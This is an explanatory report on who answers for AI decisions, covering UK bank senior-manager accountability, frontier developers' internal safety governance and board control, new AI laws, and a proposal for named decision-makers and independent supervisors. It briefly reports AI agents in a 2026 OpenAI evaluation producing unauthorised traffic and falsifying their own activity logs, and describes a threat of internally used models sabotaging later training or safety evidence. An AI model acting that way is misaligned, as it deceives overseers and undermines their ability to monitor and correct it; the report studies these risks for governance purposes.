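A prosecution can also distort the lessons of an accident. In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and caused a huge explosion. Prosecutors argued that the companies running the depot had not taken critical safety audits seriously. SHP, a health and safety magazine, disputed this. It reported that the audits were mostly positive and that the companies had acted on them, but that the auditors had not looked closely enough at daily operations. If so, the main lesson was to improve the audits, and telling managers to take them more seriously would have achieved little.

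Aviation deals with the conflict mostly by separating the people who study mistakes from the people who punish them. In 1975 the US aviation regulator began offering pilots limited immunity for reporting their own unintentional mistakes. Many pilots distrusted a scheme run by the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing its findings. The scheme still runs, but the immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

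The European regulation similarly requires each company to designate people who handle the reports independently and keep names confidential. Safety authorities and the justice system must also agree in advance how to balance prosecutions against the need for people to keep sharing safety information. A company that makes such arrangements only after an accident will find it much harder to persuade staff to trust them.

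Separation may prevent the regulator from using the most revealing evidence. The regulator can still collect test results, budgets and emails, and interview people itself, but this takes longer and some guilty managers will escape punishment. That seems worth accepting to get reports from junior staff, who see many more problems than a regulator does and are rarely the people it most needs to punish.

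The same bargain cannot fully cover the named person. Immunity for everything they admitted would defeat the purpose of naming them, but without immunity they have a reason to be guarded. An inquiry should therefore be able to reconstruct what happened from records and protected staff, including which warnings reached the named person and what they did next, without depending on that person's confession. The regulator can also reduce the incentive to stay silent by punishing concealment much more severely than an honest mistake that the manager reports promptly.

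## What a bank's senior manager can answer for when AI decides

British financial regulation already makes named individuals accountable for AI. Banks use AI to detect fraud, assess credit risk and answer customers. If an AI wrongly refuses someone a loan, the regulator still needs a senior manager to question, and it is not always obvious which one.

### Why no senior manager is in charge of AI

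Each senior manager answers for the AI used in their own area, so the head of lending answers for an AI that assesses loans. The PRA and the FCA could have created a senior management function for AI instead. They began consulting on how to regulate the technology in the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), but according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, firms replied that the SMCR was already sufficient, and the regulators agreed.

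There are good reasons not to make a separate executive responsible for AI. The head of lending knows what a bad loan looks like and controls the lending policy, the staff and much of the budget, while an AI executive would probably have less of that knowledge and power. Banks also use AI in so many departments that one person could not follow it all closely. Under the present arrangement, as FD Capital put it, nobody gets to say "that is the AI person's job", but if there were an AI executive, other managers might stop checking the AI used in their own departments.

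The main objection is that several managers are involved with the same system. The head of lending decides how to use it, the chief risk officer challenges the evidence that it works, and the chief operations officer keeps it running. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that many people may be involved in approving an AI tool and in its later performance. It expects many firms to focus on the chief operations officer. That officer may know when the system is down but not when it is refusing applicants it should accept.

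A bank may use one model for lending, complaints and fraud. If an update improves how the model handles complaints but worsens its lending decisions, each department could assume that another has tested the update.

The regulators seem right to make the head of lending answer for lending decisions, but somebody should also be responsible for what departments share. A new prescribed responsibility could require one existing senior manager to keep a register of the bank's AI systems and make sure every affected department tests each change. The SMCR already makes one senior manager responsible for certification in this way. Even without such a rule, a bank can write the duty into someone's statement of responsibilities. In its *Mills Review*, the accountancy firm Grant Thornton expects most senior managers to need some AI duties in their statements.

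### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, the work included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills also received 140 written submissions.

Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, sorted uses of AI into five levels of autonomy, drawing on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named for the human's role, so the "observer" at level 5 is a person watching an AI work. The table applies the levels to a loan application and gives Mills's view of how well the SMCR works at each.

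| Level | Human's role | What the AI does with a loan application | How well the SMCR copes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises bank statements when a loan officer asks | Works effectively |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works out with the officer what the applicant can afford | Works effectively |
| 3 | Consultant | Recommends a decision, which the officer makes | Works effectively, but staff may need to challenge the AI |
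| 4 | Approver | Prepares the decision and the offer for the officer to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer | Grants and refuses loans within set limits while staff monitor the results | Meaningful human control is hard to evidence |

Mills gave two main reasons for the strain at levels 4 and 5. The first is opacity, meaning the bank may be unable to establish why the AI refused a particular applicant. The second is model drift, where a model that passed its tests later performs differently because customers, products or the economy have changed. Together they could leave the regulator with harmful results for which nobody was responsible in practice.

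Mills still considered accountability clear at level 5, because a senior manager's name remains on the statement of responsibilities. But that accountability becomes difficult to exercise. This is how Elish's moral crumple zones form, with the same person still taking the blame after control has moved elsewhere.

Mills thought technology might ease the problem, because future models could be less opaque and better testing tools could help managers show they took reasonable steps. He also argued that in a race to adopt AI, personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. This is plausible, since a company cannot serve an industry ban on its chief executive's behalf. But regulators have rarely punished senior managers for poor oversight, so the restraint may be weak.

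No firm told Mills that the SMCR's model of accountability should change. But firms had reason to prefer rules they already follow over new AI rules, so this is only modest evidence that the regime will work for AI.

### One lending department at five levels

Suppose Nadia is head of lending at a bank that gets 10,000 personal loan applications a week. To answer for the decisions AI makes on them, she needs to know how well the AI is working, and be able to change how the bank uses it and stop it if necessary.

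At level 1, the senior manager can have officers compare some of the AI's summaries with the original bank statements. If the summaries leave out debts, she can tell staff not to use them to check for debts, or withdraw the tool the same day. Lending would continue, but more slowly.

At level 2 the officer and the AI both contribute to the calculation, so it may be unclear later which of them made a mistake. Nadia can solve this by recording what the AI suggested and what the officer changed. If she sees from the record that officers often correct the AI's rent estimates, she can have them enter the rent themselves. She can still withdraw the AI without much trouble, because her officers do this work every day.

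At level 3 the officers make the decisions, but they may be accepting whatever the AI recommends. If they overrule it only once in a thousand cases, either the AI is excellent or they have stopped checking. Nadia can find out by adding old applications with deliberately bad recommendations to their caseload and counting how many they catch. She can then retrain the officers, or make them record their own view before they see the AI's. Stopping the AI is still practical as long as the officers keep their skills.

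Her evidence starts to weaken at Level 4. If ten officers authorise all 10,000 decisions, each handles 1,000 a week, which leaves a little over two minutes per application. At that pace, a signature doesn't prove that the officer thought about the loan. Mills warned that oversight can fail when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI. Nadia could require a full review of every refusal and every large loan, but she would need more officers, and the bank would lose much of the saving from using AI.

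At level 5 no officer sees most applications, so Nadia knows only what her monitoring picks up. Suppose the AI normally wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and a change in the economy raises this to 4%. If staff recheck 100 decisions a week, they should find about two errors in a normal week and four in a bad one, too small a difference to notice reliably. They would need to recheck about 500 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take five weeks, during which the AI would wrongly refuse an extra 1,000 people. Rechecking 500 a week would reduce that number to about 200.

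Nadia can change the AI's limits, for example by lowering the largest loan it can grant, but switching it off is much harder. If an officer needs half an hour to assess an application without AI, 10,000 applications a week would take about 133 officers. A bank that has kept only ten officers would have to stop most of its lending if it switched off the AI.

A head of lending was arguably an observer even before AI. Nadia never decided 10,000 loans a week herself, and nobody thought that made her accountability meaningless. But her officers were easier to oversee in some ways. They had their own conduct rules, and an investigator could ask them what they had been thinking. They also made different mistakes from one another, whereas an AI can make the same mistake with every similar applicant on the same morning. The AI has no duties that a regulator could enforce, and Mills cites the Law Commission's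 confirmation that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system.

At level 5, Nadia can therefore still produce evidence that she took reasonable steps, but it has to come from decisions she made before anything went wrong. A regulator could ask why she chose to recheck 100 decisions instead of 500, who had the power to suspend the AI, and whether they had ever practised doing so. To answer well, she would need to have settled these matters before launch.

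### The demand for guidance

Managers like Nadia would find this easier if they knew what the regulator expected. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance on AI by the end of the year, covering how existing consumer protection rules apply and what senior managers must do about harm from AI. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that lawyers also called for clearer rules that month because managers could be liable for AI failings.

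The FCA decided to publish examples instead of new rules. In a June blog post reported by FOW (2026), it confirmed that it would rely on the SMCR and its other existing frameworks. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA used an online survey to collect good and poor examples from the market.

The result, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October. It also draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and on AI systems that firms have tested with its help. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the three areas it covers: the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping services running when something breaks). The FCA's chief data officer gave an accompanying speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). LawFuel reports that the FCA is already building Mills's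 recommendations into its work.

Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, listed weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the problems the FCA had found. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expected it to respond with closer supervision and enforcement. The FCA presented its criticisms as "areas for improvement", which does not mean that the firms broke the law. But the SMCR is supposed to prevent unclear accountability, so finding it across the industry strengthens the case for giving shared AI systems an explicit owner.

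The guidance met the committee's deadline, but it may not have given managers what they wanted. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that it does little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Firms disagree about how much more guidance the FCA should provide. Some members of TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

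A detailed checklist would give managers more certainty, but it would also encourage them to do only what is on the list. It could also go out of date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. Worked examples with numbers might be a good compromise. The FCA could describe a lending system at level 5, state how many decisions the bank rechecked and how quickly it could suspend the AI, and explain whether that was enough. Managers with different systems could adapt the reasoning.

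### When another company built the model

Nadia's bank may not have built its AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most (Bank of England, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, as reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The supplier can change the model, and the bank may not know what data went into it or why its answers have shifted.

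Nadia is still accountable. Mills accepted that parts of a model's behaviour can be outside a manager's direct control, but held that firms and individuals still answer for the outcomes. The law firm CMS advises that complexity is not a valid defence. The consultancy Jaywing objects that lenders are liable for AI they cannot fully audit or control, while the FCA's powers do not cover the companies that train the models.

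This is less unfair than it sounds, because the bank chose to use the model. Nadia can insist on a contract that gives the bank notice of every change and lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. She can run each version on several thousand past applications and compare the results. She can also keep a simpler model ready as a replacement. Carlos Abarca's case at TSB is a warning against relying on the supplier's assurances instead. If Nadia does all this and the model still fails in a way no competent manager would have detected, she is not at fault.

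Smaller banks may struggle to get those terms from a large AI company. In April 2026, after talking to around 140 firms, the FCA acknowledged that assessing suppliers' use of AI against a firm's own risk framework was a "challenge" (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). Its October guidance also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). If a bank can neither test a model nor refuse an update, the reasonable step may be to use the model only at levels 1 to 3.

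Some harm can't be seen from inside any one bank. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 4% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.16% of people who apply to both are wrongly refused by both. If both banks use the same model and it makes the same mistakes about the same people, the figure is 4%, or 25 times as high. Yet the records Nadia and her counterpart at the other bank see would look no worse.

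Regulators have one way to oversee suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators then oversee the services it provides to finance. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) also sets out expectations for technology providers that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Neither measure makes a named person at an AI developer answer to a financial regulator for how the company trained its model or why it released it.

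The SMCR can therefore hold someone accountable for deploying AI if they can test it, limit it and switch it off. But these decisions cover only one bank's use of a model. Nadia has no say in what the developer trains the model to do, which dangers it tests for or whether it releases the model. Some of the most serious harms would also involve no decision of hers. If criminals use a powerful model to break into a bank's computers, no manager at the bank chose to deploy it, and the developer made the important safety decisions.

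## Who decides on safety inside frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer must decide whether to begin a major training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model), whether to let its own staff use the model, and whether to release it to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published who decides on release. At OpenAI it is the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive and a safety officer together. The companies have published less about who decides on training and internal use. None of the new AI laws makes a named individual answer for any of these decisions.

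Using a model internally can matter as much as releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that an AI company relies on heavily could sabotage the company's work, for example by manipulating the training of later models or the evidence of their safety. This could happen before any customer uses the model.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic comes closest to having an accountable manager for AI safety. It promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It kept the post when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in four smaller revisions since. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current.

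The officer is a member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The duties include:

- proposing changes to the policy and deciding how to interpret it
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing whether the work gets enough resources
- dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy

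Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead with its plans to develop and deploy models. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

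Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve the report only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing. For example, if a new model would make it easier to build a biological weapon but rival models already offer nearly as much help, Anthropic could argue that its own model adds little danger. This is close to the "someone else would have" excuse that Thompson rejected. Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but it is also convenient for a company to believe, so it makes sense that two executives cannot accept the argument by themselves.

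The chief executive and the officer share the ordinary decision, and the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. Read literally, the policy requires both to approve a plan, so either could block it. But it doesn't say who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. A chief executive who can do both could replace an officer who disagrees, which weakens the officer's veto in the only cases where it matters.

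Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the current Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer. A co-founder has more influence than a hired compliance manager and is harder to push aside. But a chief science officer also runs the research that produces new models. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme assigns safety oversight and production to separate groups.

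Other people at Anthropic can object. At least 200 employees receive each unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. They can report to an executive who does not work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

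These arrangements fit public releases better than training or internal use. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. Staff could therefore use the model for a month or more before outsiders read about the danger. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. The policy does not require separate approval to start a training run. That decision falls under the general power over development plans.

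Anthropic's account of its own lapses shows how little personal accountability the post has involved. In a review of the policy's first year, the company admitted finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal, promised to track compliance better, and relaxed the rule it had broken by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but Anthropic did not identify anyone who should have met the original deadline.

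Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clearly has the power to stop a release. On 30 November 2026 he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, which made it a difficult time to disappoint investors. No public case has tested whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could impose such a pause against Amodei's wishes.

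### OpenAI's chief executive and safety committee

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This makes one person clearly responsible for the decision, but an outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's framework whether Altman or a deputy decided on a particular model.

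The Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, can overrule them. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is a stronger check than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases, and it is presumably harder for OpenAI to drop than a company policy.

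The committee's independence is less certain. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

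A committee that can block a decision is useful only if it hears about problems in time. It depends on the organisation it oversees for much of its information, as Anthropic's trust does.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers' 2025 frameworks assigned decisions to groups or left the decision-maker unclear. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required an appropriate governance body to judge whether the safety argument for a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability was adequate before general release. It extended the same approach to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google has several internal councils that review such questions, so "appropriate" leaves some doubt about which one makes the final decision.

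Meta's framework of early 2025 let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it intended to designate risk owners, each responsible for one area such as cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI. Dividing responsibility this way is better than a general promise that everyone will be careful, but a stated intention to appoint risk owners does not show who they are or whether one of them could stop a release that the company's leaders wanted.

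| Developer | Who approves a public release | Kind of decision-maker | Who else can stop it | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two posts | Board and trust, if the case depends on competitors | The same two posts, with no separate approval for a training run |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | One post | Safety and Security Committee | Less clear than release |
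| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Appropriate" governance body | Committee | Unclear | Review of some large-scale internal use |
| Meta (2025) | Leadership team | Group of executives | Unclear | Less clear than release |
| xAI (2025) | Unclear | Risk owners planned for each area | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the five frameworks works like a bank's responsibilities map. A supervisor could not use any of them to find the name of the person who should have tested a particular model for a particular danger. Companies may keep better records internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

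### How the safety frameworks score

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%.

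One group of criteria covers decision-making, including whether each risk has an owner, whether managers have a risk committee, and whether the company has a set procedure for go/no-go decisions. Others cover independent challenge, internal audit and board oversight. The median score across all the governance criteria was 20%.

Scores for having a dedicated executive risk officer were especially low. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

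Governance should be one of the easier things to improve, since a company can write down who owns the risk of cyberattacks without any new scientific discovery. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that this is because companies can copy governance from older industries, while parts of AI risk analysis have yet to be invented.

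The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company could have a powerful risk officer and not mention it, or describe an impressive post whose holder is ignored in practice. Scoring also involves judgement, so the difference between 18% and 20% means little, but judgement is less likely to explain why eight companies scored zero on the same simple question.

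The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Stelling and colleagues criticised companies for measuring their risks relative to competitors, because standards could then slip across the industry. Anthropic's present policy allows such comparisons, but requires the extra approvals described above. Anthropic's old score is therefore a poor guide to how the new policy would score, except on the officer's post, which has changed little.

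They also found that companies often reserve the right to do what seems appropriate at the time. Phrases such as "may consider" leave it unclear whether a company will pause development and who has the final decision or a veto. This is a problem for any regime based on reasonable steps, because an executive cannot easily fail in a duty that the company has described so loosely.

### What the law requires

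California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it. The law covers risks from internal use as well as from public release. It does not require a developer to name a responsible executive.

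If a developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The company would pay the penalty, not an executive, and the amount would be tiny relative to its revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

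SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a given report. A director who has received a report would find it harder to plead ignorance later, though the law sets no personal penalty for ignoring it.

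New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it did not make them personally liable. Later amendments weakened that requirement and brought the Act much closer to California's law. The developer is liable for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

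The European Union goes furthest in dividing up responsibility. Its AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. In the code's commitment on allocating responsibility, signatories agree to assign four jobs:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as research and product development.
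- Support and monitoring goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
- Assurance, which means checking that the whole arrangement works, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code therefore combines a rough version of the banks' responsibilities map with the resource requirement used in aviation. It also addresses the conflict between Kaplan's two jobs, because a chief science officer could own the risks of research but should not be the only executive who monitors them.

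The code assigns jobs inside a company, but the legal duty stays with the company. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A fine that large could influence a board's decisions, but no executive would pay it personally, and the Act does not provide for banning executives from the industry.

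Companies can also decline to sign the code. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on responsibility. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. A voluntary promise does not by itself put a legal duty on a company, let alone on the executive who signed for it. If a company misled investors about whether it was keeping such a promise, a regulator might be able to act, as the SEC tried to do over SolarWinds' security statement, but the penalty would be for misleading investors rather than for the unsafe decision.

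| Measure | Does an individual have a safety duty? | Who faces a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The 2025 text required designated senior personnel, without personal liability | The developer |
| EU code of practice | The company assigns responsibilities to executives and others | The provider, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Nobody, for breaking the promise alone |

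### Seen in May, understood in July

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why making someone responsible for a release is not enough. Somebody saw unauthorised traffic during an evaluation of AI agents in May, but the company did not recognise it as a warning until July.

OpenAI's published roles do not settle who should recognise that an odd entry in a test's records needs attention. The Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a designate makes the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can step in, but all of them depend on someone more junior to make that judgement first. Someone also needs the power to suspend the test while the entry is investigated, and the published roles do not identify that person either.

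The radar crew in the Black Hawk shootdown had only 60 seconds to respond to the alert about the helicopters. OpenAI had far more time, so lack of time is a poor explanation. Perhaps nobody was responsible for following up unexpected traffic, or each team thought another was doing it. Or perhaps the person responsible looked at the traffic but did not know enough about the test to see what it meant.

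Naming an owner would help in the first two cases but not much in the third, because someone who sees only part of the evidence can reach the wrong conclusion even if the company has clearly assigned them the job. They would need to talk to the people who designed the evaluation and know what traffic it was supposed to produce.

The delay also points to a weakness in incident-reporting laws. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A company that sees a signal in May but doesn't understand it until July can argue that it discovered the incident in July. So whether or not this incident met the law's definition, the deadline does little to speed up the interpretation of signals, the stage at which OpenAI lost most of its time.

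### Who can remove a chief executive

Since chief executives have so much power over safety decisions, it matters who can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted the decision. But a board that cannot enforce a dismissal over trust would probably also struggle to enforce one over safety.

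The OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the company. According to Fortune (2026), Altman selected the current board himself. Fried, a critic quoted in the same article, argues that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023 and that the arrangement has to work for decades, with successors who may be less "congenial". The directors still have the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they know that most of those who used it against Altman in 2023 left the board when he was reinstated.

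The position is simpler at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and has long held a majority of the shareholder votes. If the directors dismissed him, he could soon use those votes to replace them.

Anthropic has a more complicated answer. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, divides control over the board's seven seats:

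- The trust elects and can generally remove a majority of the directors, currently four. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.
- The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.
- Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders.
- Employees who are not co-founders get a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters.

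The four directors whom the trust elects could dismiss Amodei by a simple majority of the board, even if the other three objected. The trust cannot dismiss him directly. If its directors refused to act, it would have to replace them, and the new directors might also refuse.

One of the employees' limited votes could restrict the trust's control over a board seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust tries to appoint that director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

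Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders elect three of the seven directors, so if the employees back a designated director who sides with the founders, that makes a majority of four. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote earlier. Employees may know more about safety inside the company than the trustees do, but many own shares, which gives them a financial reason to keep a successful chief executive.

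A vacant board seat can also change the result of a vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the rules before the share sale, when one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to dismiss him and the other three had voted to keep him, he would have had the casting vote, unless a conflict-of-interest rule prevented it. The trust could have avoided this by filling the seat. loops expected Anthropic to amend the rules again before the sale, so the tie-break may no longer apply.

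The founders' control can end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of them cannot agree how to vote, their special share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. This would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also slow down shareholders who wanted to replace the board for ignoring a danger.

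The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, both elected by the trust, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the share filing to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision, and the board may hear of it only afterwards.

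## Whether a senior managers regime would suit frontier AI

In autumn 2026, several people proposed making named individuals answer for decisions about dangerous AI models, while others wanted the companies to answer for more. They disagreed about who should be accountable, who should check the decisions, and whether to punish anyone before a disaster.

### "Who Can Say No?"

The most detailed plan comes from Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*. They want every frontier developer to answer three questions in public:

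- Who inside the company can stop a decision, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A developer that has never stopped anything can say so instead. Anthropic's published policy would fail this test because it describes the Responsible Scaling Officer's job without naming who holds it.

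Rosenbacke and colleagues then propose requiring the company to complete a written record of every important decision before acting on it. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. The outcome is added later. These decisions include the final release and earlier choices, such as which tests staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

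The public would see a summary, while an independent supervisor would see the full record, including the challengers' names. Junior staff could therefore object without the whole industry learning who they were. If an executive overrode a warning, the summary would name the executive. A review after a serious failure would judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, much as the reasonable-steps test does. Writing the record in advance fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability works best when people know about it before they decide.

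AI agents would have their own register. Each agent would need a named owner, a one-line purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. It would have only the permissions its purpose requires. A separate system would log what the agent does, because the agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident falsified their own activity logs.

The supervisor would be a team working inside the developer with the same access as employees. Participating developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. The team could stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. It would normally take a concern to a named senior person first, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The person with the power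 to stop these activities would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators similar access, but not the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this makes the evaluators closer to auditors than to bank supervisors, but admit that a supervisor may not use its powers. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

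The last measure is to publish two times for each model. The first is how long the company took to build it, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The second is how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. Neither time shows that a model is safe, since a long review can be a bad one. But if building keeps getting faster and reviewing does not, the company is probably carrying unanswered questions from one model into the next, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". Each developer would also publish a list of the checks it must finish before taking the next step.

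For now, they ask only for publication, which one company can do alone. Giving the supervisor the power to stop a company would require a contract and eventually a law, because a company could abandon the contract if stopping were expensive.

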